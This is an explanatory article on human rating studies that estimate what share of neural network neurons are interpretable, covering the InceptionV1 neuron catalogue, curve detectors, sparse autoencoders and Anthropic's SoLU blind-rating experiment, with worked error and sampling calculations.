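# Human rating studies of how many neurons are interpretable

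## How a rating study of neurons works

A human rating study of neurons estimates what share of a neural network's neurons respond to something a person can name. Researchers show people inputs that activate a neuron, such as photographs or snippets of text, and ask whether those inputs have something in common. The result is the percentage of neurons the raters could make sense of. It depends on the network, but also on which inputs the raters saw, what they were asked to look for and who they were.

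### Neurons and their activations

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another one, and so on through a series of layers. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron. The number there for a given input is the neuron's activation.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, most rating studies look at the MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). An MLP layer handles each token, a word or piece of a word, separately. It takes the vector x that represents the token, computes a weighted sum for every neuron, and passes each sum through an activation function σ, so that in the simplest version neuron i has the activation

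a_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i)

where w_i and b_i are numbers that the network learned in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who also ran one of the main rating studies, explain why single neurons are worth looking at. Because σ acts on each coordinate by itself, the coordinates differ from all the other directions one could draw through the layer's activations, and it becomes plausible (not certain) that meaningful properties of the input line up with them.

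Convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, apply each small filter at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Researchers count the channel as one neuron, or "unit", because every number in it comes from the same weights.

Some neurons are easy to describe. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. These neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one kind of input. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. It is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The inputs don't seem to share a subtle visual property, because a feature visualization (an image that an algorithm builds to activate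 the neuron strongly) shows cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers want to know what fraction of neurons are interpretable because tracing a computation from neuron to neuron is hard when neurons have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is in effect 25 connections. The fraction also helps researchers compare network designs and decide whether neurons are the right unit to study.

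The main alternative to the neuron is the sparse autoencoder feature, a direction in activation space that can combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few of its own units at a time, and each unit supplies one such direction.

Later studies often have people rate sparse autoencoder features alongside neurons, and the neurons are usually rated less interpretable. But it is still an open question whether features are better than neurons for studying models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

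### From neurons to a percentage

A study starts by choosing neurons, either all of them or a random sample. The percentage it reports describes the group it chose from. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL from those whose machine-written descriptions had already scored at least 0.8 in an automated test. This is a sensible way to check the best descriptions, but it gives no estimate for an ordinary neuron. A study can also design its sample to cover the network evenly. For one of the two models in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), each of five raters judged one sparse autoencoder feature from every combination of layer, place in the layer and training method, for a total of 150 features.

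To choose examples for each neuron, researchers next run a dataset through the network, record the neuron's activation on every input and rank the inputs by activation. Most studies then take the inputs with the highest activations. They could instead sample from the full range of positive activations, or add inputs that don't activate the neuron.

The pattern a rater finds in a neuron can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia reported historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A rater who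 had seen only the Quora sentences would have named the meaning of songs as the neuron's subject with some confidence. Across four datasets, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The effect may be weaker for MLP neurons, because the neurons in this study are coordinates of BERT's output vector for a sentence, and random directions through the same space produced patterns just as often.

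Researchers also choose how to display each neuron to raters. They can shade text to show how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and for images they may add a feature visualization. Some displays include contrasting examples. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a display with nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. When a study compares models, the display should also hide where each neuron comes from and shuffle their order. This blind rating stops raters from favouring the model they hope will win.

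The rater then needs a rule for deciding whether a neuron counts as interpretable. Elhage and colleagues asked for a single rule or category that explains at least 80% of the strongest firings. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted a pattern that covered three sentences out of ten. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, raters chose between Yes, Maybe and No, so someone had to decide how to count the Maybes.

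Raters can also give a score. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers wrote a description and rated interpretability from 0 to 100, and random neurons averaged 32.6. This average doesn't measure the share of neurons that are interpretable, because it could come from a third of the neurons scoring 100 and the rest near zero, or from every neuron scoring about 33.

Finally, the researchers combine the verdicts. With one rater per neuron, they count the neurons judged interpretable. With several, they also need a rule for handling disagreements, and the choice of rule can noticeably change the result. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), and only one annotator found a pattern for another two. Counting those two would have raised the figure to 88%.

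Studies usually combine ratings from larger groups by majority vote or by averaging. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a Bayesian method, which accounts for how likely a concept was to be present in an image before anyone answered. The study's raters judged whether the concept was present, and erred about 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If a concept appears in 1% of images and raters make independent errors at that rate, three yes answers out of three still leave only a 75% chance that the concept is there. The same arithmetic applies to judgments of whether a neuron is interpretable, if few neurons in the network are.

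### Three claims behind one percentage

The claim that "40% of neurons are interpretable" can mean that a plausible description exists for 40% of neurons, that the description is correct for 40%, or that 40% are monosemantic. Rating studies measure plausibility, but readers tend to take the claim to mean one of the other two.

A description is plausible when it fits the examples on display. Correctness asks for a good deal more. On the definition that Huang and colleagues use, a description is correct if the neuron activates on all the inputs that fit it and on no others. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how a plausible description can fail this test. They imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate descriptions then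 do as follows:

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the top examples sees two dogs and a cat. Both "animal" and "pet" fit all three. The rater can't tell which label is right, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo aren't shown. In the table's terms, rating top examples measures recall but not precision.

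The gap can be large in practice. When Huang and colleagues tested their 300 descriptions, written by the language model GPT-4, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The automated score used to select these descriptions did not predict which ones would do well on the test, as its correlation with the test result was −0.1. All 300 had high scores, though, which makes any correlation harder to see. The test is also strict because it counts any activation above zero, and people might write better descriptions than GPT-4 did in 2023. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a description that looks good on a handful of examples is probably right.

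Showing that an interpretation of a single neuron is correct takes a lot of work. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence, including synthetic curves at different angles, the weights that feed the neuron, and a reimplementation with weights they set by hand. Even then, they allow that some other, rare input might activate the neuron. Nobody does this for hundreds of neurons, so rating studies assess only whether an interpretation is plausible.

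Whether a neuron is monosemantic is a separate question from whether its description is correct. "Cat heads, car fronts or paws" may correctly describe a polysemantic neuron, and the pets neuron could be monosemantic even if its rater writes "animal". Whether the pets neuron is monosemantic depends on how finely one divides the world, because "pet" sounds like one thing and "dogs and cats" like two. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that face either way, and most people would call that one subject. Elhage and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, though they find it much simpler to suppose there is none.

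A neuron may also be monosemantic only when it activates strongly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neurons against transcoder features. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer, and its features are closely related to those of a sparse autoencoder. Neurons of the language model Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as the transcoder features on a sorting test that used only top activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the full activation range.

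### False positives, false negatives and sampling error

A false positive is a neuron that a rater marks as interpretable, although closer inspection would show that the description is wrong. A false negative is a neuron with a simple, correct description that the rater doesn't find.

False positives arise partly because people are good at finding patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this by mixing in 29 sets of ten random sentences unrelated to any neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the sets, and at least one did in 52%. A study that counts a neuron as interpretable when just one annotator finds a pattern could therefore report that about half of its neurons are interpretable even if they meant nothing. Few studies include such a control, and it detects only patterns that arise by chance, not inexact labels such as "animal" for "pet".

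False negatives occur when raters rush or don't know the subject matter. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, apparently to help detect the edges of objects. Olah and colleagues found these neurons confusing at first and simple later. A rater with a minute or two per neuron would quite likely have marked them as uninterpretable.

The two errors can cancel. If t is the true share of interpretable neurons, a the rate of false positives among the other neurons and b the rate of false negatives among the interpretable ones, a study will on average report

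t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

If 40 of 100 neurons are interpretable, raters with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 wrongly accept 12 of the 60 uninterpretable neurons and miss 12 of the 40 interpretable ones. The study correctly reports that 40% are interpretable, but 12 of the 40 neurons on its list are not.

Sampling error is the easy part. If a study rates n randomly chosen neurons and finds a fraction p, the 95% margin on either side is approximately

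1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 100 and p = 0.5, the square root is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and the margin is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. A reported 50% is therefore compatible with 40% to 60% of the network's neurons meeting the rule. For the 25 BERT neurons, with p = 0.8, the margin is about 16 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many neurons. A study that rates every neuron in a layer has no sampling error for that layer, but rating more neurons doesn't correct for false positives and false negatives.

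Comparing two models takes more neurons than estimating the interpretable fraction for one model with the same precision. If raters judge 100 neurons from each model and find about half interpretable in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

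## Cataloguing every neuron in the first five layers of InceptionV1

In 2020 Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published a catalogue of all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. It grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The team sorted the neurons into families with similar behaviour, such as curve detectors or colour-contrast detectors, and left the rest as "other units". They didn't judge whether each neuron was interpretable. The share of neurons in named families doesn't measure the interpretable fraction, because the families can include uninterpretable neurons and leave out interpretable ones.

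The early layers suit such a project because they have few neurons and are close enough to the pixels that a researcher can trace each neuron's inputs in only a few steps.

### How the team studied each neuron

The team used feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights from the previous layer and to the next one, which is far more than raters see in most other studies.

Dataset examples often leave several interpretations of a neuron open, because photographs contain plenty that has nothing to do with the neuron. Feature visualization can help narrow these down. It starts from random noise and, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out, every pixel that differs from the noise does so because the change made the neuron activate more strongly. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah discussed a neuron in a later layer that activates on photographs of dogs.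 It might respond to the whole head, to the snout, or to a kind of fur found only on the head. Its feature visualization has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which favours the whole-head interpretation.

Weights can also rule out a wrong label. In the fourth layer, a few neurons respond to black-and-white images. A rater who saw only the images might reasonably write "old photographs". But almost all of the large weights into such a neuron are negative and come from colour detectors in the layer before, so the neuron roughly computes

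NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …)

and responds to the absence of colour, whatever the picture shows.

Some neurons later got whole articles, while the team spent only a few minutes on many others. This is understandable, since even five minutes per neuron would take 88 hours, but it means the catalogue's entries rest on very different amounts of evidence.

### The families in each layer

The families become more complex from layer to layer:

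| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabors, Gabor-like neurons, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, high-low frequency, small circles and eyes, triangles, black and white, brightness gradients |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, early heads, curves, circles and spirals, fur, colour centre-surround |

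A Gabor filter responds to an edge at one angle and position, with a particular side dark. A complex Gabor still responds if the edge shifts a little or its dark and light sides swap, because the neuron combines several simple Gabor filters, including pairs that are negatives of each other. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine these with other cues for where one object ends and another begins.

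Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter review of the catalogue, puts 85% of the neurons in conv2d0, or about 54 of 64, in the layer's two main families. Line detectors make up about 25% of conv2d2, or 48 neurons. The neurons in mixed3b fall into more than a dozen categories, and no single theme dominates. According to Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, 30 neurons in mixed3b are curve-related, about 6% of the layer. The team also published the taxonomy as data files, one per layer, that list the neurons by family.

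In his talk, Olah roughly estimated "coverage" of the early layers as a whole at 80%. If he meant the five catalogued layers, that is about 845 neurons, leaving about 210. The figure depends heavily on mixed3b, which has 45% of the neurons. Olah was also estimating, as an expert, how much his own team understood, so the figure isn't comparable with percentages from studies where raters apply a fixed rule.

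The 80% figure also doesn't apply to the rest of InceptionV1. Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Excluding the first five layers, that leaves about 2,150 of 8,950, or 24%. Part of the drop must come from the team having spent less time on later layers, but the later neurons are probably also harder to understand. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert surveyed the network from layer 3a onwards for *Feature Visualization* (2017) and noted that neurons reacting to several unrelated concepts start to appear at layer 4d, four layers after the catalogue stops.

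### Why a family is not a verdict

The team described the families as ad hoc. They suspected that some were "real", called many others "categories of convenience", and had low confidence in some. They used the families to help researchers navigate the network and to break it into manageable pieces. They left open whether the families reflect real clusters in what the network has learned or are just a useful but otherwise fairly arbitrary scheme.

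A neuron's place in a family may mean only that it resembles the other neurons there. For example, the "double curve" detectors of mixed3b have a name and a recognisable pattern, but each responds to curves in two very different orientations, so they are arguably polysemantic.

Conversely, a neuron with a clear but unusual role might end up among the "other units", because a family needs several similar members. Other neurons are just hard to describe. The team found this frustrating in mixed3b, where many neurons have no simple description in terms of edges, colours or shapes but are not yet specific to an object either. Some seem to be early steps towards detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. These neurons may well have a consistent role that the next layer uses, even though nobody has a good phrase for it.

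Sorting the neurons by hand had an advantage over automatic methods, which can only pick from a fixed list of concepts. The team compared its families with the output of Network Dissection, a program that matches neurons to labelled concepts. The program had matched one neuron to cats, but that neuron seems to respond to whiskers pointing left.

### What a census by experts can and can't show

The experts who sorted the neurons knew which network and layer each one came from, and they had a stake in the outcome because their research programme depended on neurons being meaningful. No second rater sorted the same neurons independently, so there is no agreement rate. The team also did not include a control like the random sentences of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

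It is hard to say how much this inflated the families. Someone who has already seen curve detectors at eight orientations will recognise a ninth at once, and will also be readier to accept a doubtful one. But these experts could check their impressions against weights and circuits, and they were willing to leave neurons unsorted. For the neurons they examined for only a few minutes, though, the evidence is little better than one person's impression.

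A census avoids sampling error and also catches small families of neurons. Only ten of the 480 neurons in mixed3b are the curve detectors that the team later studied. A random sample of 50 neurons from that layer would contain about one of them, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Even a sample that included two or three would hardly reveal that the ten neurons are rotated versions of one another and together cover most orientations. A census also lets readers who doubt an entry look up that neuron and its strongest connections, which they can't do with only a percentage.

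### Testing the curve detectors

The team chose the curve detectors for much closer study. They separated several claims that people conflate when they say that a neuron "detects curves". The neuron should respond to the curve itself, not to something that tends to occur with curves. It should respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. It should have no second, unrelated function. Together, the neurons should cover all orientations.

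Most of the work on photographs concerned a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks, so a rater who saw only top examples could easily have labelled it "clocks". The team looked for what in each image activated the neuron by multiplying the previous layer's activations by the neuron's weights and visualizing the result, which consisted of curves.

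One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The images came in equal numbers from each band of activation strength, including negative values (the sum before the activation function sets everything below zero to zero). Each image went into one of four groups:

- a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation
- an imperfect curve, for example one that was too flat or slightly rotated
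- an unrelated image, with no curve
- an opposing curve, more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from good curves, weaker ones from flawed curves, and the most negative values from opposing curves.

The neuron's usual behaviour is less clear-cut. It fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that the neuron barely fires, or doesn't fire at all, on most of the images labelled as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They chose not to report precision and recall because labelling errors among the many weak cases would have dominated the recall figure. Even this neuron would probably do badly on Huang and colleagues' strict test, which counts every activation above zero.

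The team instead weighted each activation by its strength. If p(a) is how often activation strength a occurs, and c(a) is the fraction of images at that strength that show a curve or imperfect curve, then the share of the neuron's output that comes from curves is

Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / Σ a · p(a)

One activation of 1,000 counts as much as ten activations of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

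The team thought 55% was consistent with a true curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They had some evidence for this. After hours of labelling, the labeller had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. Visualizations also revealed subtle curves in many of the images he had marked as unrelated, and the team called the neuron superhuman in these cases. This is plausible, but the team is using the network's own internals to overrule the human label, and someone who doubted the interpretation from the start need not accept that. The 55% is best taken as the share a careful person could confirm by eye.

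Tests with artificial images avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows what is in them. The team drew curves at every orientation and at many radii. The best curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. When the team rotated images, each neuron's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred angle, and as it fell, another neuron's response rose. Sharp angles also activated the neurons when one side lay along the preferred curve, but the response grew as the team rounded the corner. However, tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response dramatically.

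The reimplementation with hand-set weights covered hundreds of neurons over five layers. All of this took months, where the team had expected a week.

They also said they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, and they took this as a reason to trust quick looks at other neuron families. That reasoning probably doesn't extend to the whole catalogue, because curve detectors are among the clearest neurons in this network.

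A quick look can also make a neuron that responds to one subject seem to respond to more than one. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, at first seemed to be a curve detector with a confusing secondary response at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that it responds to a single subject, the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

### What sparse autoencoders found in the same layers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the five catalogued layers with sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a layer's activations x as

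x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Gorton gave the autoencoders between two and eight times as many features as there were neurons to rebuild, and trained them on activations from ImageNet, the photographs on which InceptionV1 itself had trained. To avoid judging a feature by its top examples alone, she sampled images from ten equal intervals between zero and its maximum activation.

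One neuron she examined, number 44 in conv2d1, looks polysemantic, and the OpenAI team had been unable to place it in a family. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabors, all of which are common in early layers. One of the brightness-gradient features relies on neuron 44 more than on any other neuron, so a neuron that is hard to interpret alone still helps to represent an interpretable feature.

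An autoencoder can also split neurons that have a clear description. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The original ten curve detectors left gaps at some orientations, which the OpenAI team had attributed partly to the double curve detectors. Gorton found curve features that fill several of the gaps and respond to artificial curves much as the known neurons do. She also found that neuron 359, a double curve detector, splits mainly into three features: a curve detector for each of the two orientations, and a leftover double curve detector. She suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This supports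 her suspicion but doesn't prove it.

Gorton says she didn't systematically test how common these examples are. She thought them representative, but she didn't report what percentage of "other" neurons split this way, and no independent raters judged her features. Her main experiments also covered only part of the last two layers. InceptionV1 divides these layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and she trained on one branch in each. She expected features to stay within a branch, but later found that many are spread across several. In mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in her chosen branch had only about 80% of its weight there. Her autoencoders would therefore have missed some features, though this doesn't undermine the ones she found.

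Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers and extended the work to mixed4a through mixed4e. He found features for animals facing left or right, body parts and particular dog breeds, but he too gave examples rather than a full taxonomy. Neither study therefore provides a full list of features that could replace the catalogue of neurons.

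Such a census would also be difficult because the number of features isn't fixed. The orientation of a curve varies continuously around a circle, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that no single autoencoder feature can capture a whole curved structure, although a group of features can. If so, a larger autoencoder might divide the same circle into more curve detectors, and there would be no single answer to how many were missing.

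The "other" share counts neurons that experts could not place when they looked at them one at a time. Some of those neurons, like number 44, carry pieces of several interpretable features, so the share can't be read as the part of the network's early vision that is beyond understanding. The share in named families doesn't measure the part that people do understand either, since some neurons in those families, such as 359, are also mixtures. Both shares measure how well single neurons work as units of description. Nobody has yet counted how many of the leftover neurons would split as cleanly as number 44 did.

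## Blind ratings of transformer neurons under different activation functions

The InceptionV1 catalogue covers a single network, so it can't show whether a different design would produce more interpretable neurons. Testing this requires rating neurons, preferably blind, from networks that differ in one design choice. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2022 on 660 neurons from language models. They gave the MLP layers a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). In most of their models, this raised the share of neurons that raters marked as interpretable from about 35% to about 60%. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, and the team came to suspect that the new design also hides some features from raters.

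### How SoLU favours single neurons

The team started from a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. There may be more useful features (separately understandable properties of the input) than a layer has neurons, so the network could represent features as overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if each feature is rare. On this hypothesis, an activation function that penalizes spreading a feature over many neurons should lead the network to represent features with individual neurons.

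The baseline models used the activation function GELU, which is approximately

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A neuron's activation depends only on its own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and * multiplies matching entries. The softmax turns entry x_i into exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j). These values add up to 1 across the layer, so if one neuron's input is much larger than the others, its value is close to 1 and the other values are close to 0.

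Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of four neurons:

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

In the first case, each 4 gets about 48% of the total and shrinks to about 1.9, while the 1s almost vanish. In the second, one neuron gets 95%, so its input passes through nearly unchanged. In the third, the neurons share the total equally, so each keeps a quarter of its input.

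The last two vectors differ in length, so comparing them isn't quite fair. (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU shrinks it to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). A feature on one neuron therefore keeps 95% of its strength, while an equally strong feature spread over four neurons keeps 25%. With thousands of neurons, spreading can weaken a feature much more.

This argument explains why a feature should settle on one neuron, but not why a neuron should have only one feature. Two unrelated features that never occur together could share a neuron, and each would pass through SoLU at nearly full strength. The main pressure against sharing is that later layers could not easily separate the two features. One has to look at the neurons to check whether SoLU makes them monosemantic.

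### Why the models have an extra LayerNorm

In early tests, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The loss in performance was greater for larger models. One would expect this if superposition is useful to a network and SoLU suppresses it.

The team fixed the problem by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

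LN(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β

The researchers added the LayerNorm because they thought it might keep activations at a suitable scale and make training easier. With it, SoLU models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. They seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no general trend either way.

Equal performance matters for interpreting the ratings as well as for using SoLU. A weaker model might have more interpretable neurons because it has learned simpler things, in which case comparing it with a stronger model would provide little evidence about the effect of the activation function.

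### The design of the experiment

The team compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The two models of each size had the same architecture and training settings, except for SoLU and the extra LayerNorm used with it. The team took 60 neurons from each of these ten models. As a control, they also took 60 from a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, for a total of 660.

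Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, they saw about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, that contained tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired on each token. After 1–2 minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. The neurons came in random order, and the raters didn't know which model each came from.

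At one to two minutes per neuron, rating all 660 neurons once takes 11 to 22 hours, whereas the InceptionV1 team spent months studying its curve detectors. Elhage and colleagues deliberately chose speed and expected both false positives and false negatives.

The blinding may not have fully hidden which activation function a neuron used. SoLU pushes weak activations towards zero, so the snippets for a SoLU neuron may have had fewer faintly shaded tokens. Raters who had helped to design SoLU might have picked up on this, even without meaning to.

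The raters also saw SoLU activations as they were before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the network receives them after it. LayerNorm gives the same output if one multiplies all the entries of its input by the same positive number, so the softmax's denominator cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

One could therefore replace a trained SoLU model's activation function with x * exp(x) and get the same outputs. But a neuron's SoLU activation is highest where its own input is large and the other neurons' inputs are not, while its x * exp(x) activation is highest wherever its own input is largest. Raters could then see different top snippets for the same neuron and might find it more or less interpretable. The experiment doesn't show how much of SoLU's advantage comes from what the network learned and how much from the point at which the team read off the activations.

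### Results and sampling error

In models with up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of baseline neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The control's share was about halfway between those of the baseline and SoLU.

The table adds 95% intervals for the differences, calculated from the paper's percentages with the usual formula for sampling error. The paper does not report these intervals.

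| Models compared | Baseline | SoLU | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, 1 to 40 layers (60 neurons each) | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers (240 neurons each) | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers (60 neurons each) | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

For one group of 60 neurons with 60% interpretable, the margin is about 12 points either way. The margin for a difference combines the uncertainty of both groups, which gives 17 points at a single size. Pooling the four smaller sizes reduces this to

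1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 240 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 240) = 0.087

or about 9 points. A gain of 25 points is far too large to blame on which neurons the team happened to draw.

The result at 64 layers is much less certain. If each neuron received one verdict, 42% and 33% correspond to 25 and 20 neurons, a difference of five. The interval includes zero and only just includes the 25-point gain found in smaller models. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points would have required about 450 neurons from each model.

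Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters. But the gain at 64 layers is 16 points below the gain in the smaller models, with a margin of about 19, so it might not be smaller at all. There is better evidence that the 64-layer SoLU model has a lower share of interpretable neurons than the smaller SoLU models, with a drop of 18 points and a margin of about 14. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because one would think to make the comparison only after seeing the results.

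The result for the control is also uncertain. At roughly 47%, it lies 12 or 13 points from both the baseline and SoLU, but the margin of error on each difference is about 18 points. The team concluded that the LayerNorm alone may provide some but not all of the benefit. This fits the middle estimate, but the data are also compatible with the LayerNorm providing none of the benefit or all of it. The control was the only part of the blind experiment that separated the two changes, since the raters saw no neurons from a model with SoLU and no LayerNorm.

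All these intervals assume that the verdicts are independent. They may not be, since neurons in one model can resemble each other, as the curve detectors do, and the same three people supplied all the verdicts. Because the raters saw neurons from both models mixed together, a lenient rater raises both fractions, but not necessarily by the same amount, and one stricter annotator did find a larger gap. The intervals also apply only to the particular models that the team trained. The team trained one model of each kind at each size, so nobody knows how much the fraction would change if the same design were trained again from a different random start. The gap did appear at four sizes, each with a separate pair of training runs, which partly eases this concern.

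Rating errors can make the observed gap smaller than the real one or create a gap where none exists. Suppose the error rates from the earlier example, 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, hold for both models. Observed fractions of 35% and 60% would then imply true fractions of 30% and 80%, making the real gap twice the observed one. But if SoLU made uninterpretable neurons look more interpretable, the true fraction could be 30% in both models. To produce the observed gap, the false positive rate would have to rise from 20% to about 56% for the SoLU model. That is a big increase, but SoLU changes the activations that raters judge, so one can't assume that the error rates are equal.

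### What the team found in the SoLU models

Outside the blind test, the team explored SoLU neurons at greater length. In early layers, many respond to words split into several tokens, or to a token in a particular context. Three neurons respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to the English word. One middle-layer neuron responds to numbers only when they count people. In late layers, some neurons help the model write a word token by token. One fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers".

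In the one-layer model, the team could check interpretations against a neuron's effect on the output. One neuron appears to fire only on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It makes random-looking strings of mixed upper and lower case more likely as the next token, and common English words less likely. This match between when the neuron fires and what it predicts is much better evidence than a common theme in 20 snippets, but the check is this simple only in a one-layer model, where an MLP neuron affects only the output.

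The team also reported that, despite much effort, they had made almost no progress with early MLP layers in ordinary models before SoLU. Yet in their own blind ratings, they judged roughly 35% of the neurons in the one-layer baseline interpretable. These results are hard to reconcile if "interpretable" means "understood". Naming a theme in a neuron's strongest activations is probably much easier than working out what the layer does, and a fair number of the baseline neurons rated interpretable would probably have failed closer study.

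### Why the gain might shrink at 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result in the largest model. Its neurons may be interpretable but represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters can't identify in 1–2 minutes. Alternatively, something about deep networks, or how they train, may weaken SoLU's effect on the neurons themselves.

The team's impression was that the 64-layer model did have more sophisticated neurons. But if this made neurons harder to rate, the baseline's score should have dropped too, and it barely changed (33% against about 35%). The baseline neurons that pass may be mostly simple ones at any model size, while SoLU adds neurons for subtler concepts. The experiment can't settle this. Giving raters ten minutes per neuron would help, since the 64-layer SoLU model should then catch up if its neurons are more sophisticated and so harder to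 rate.

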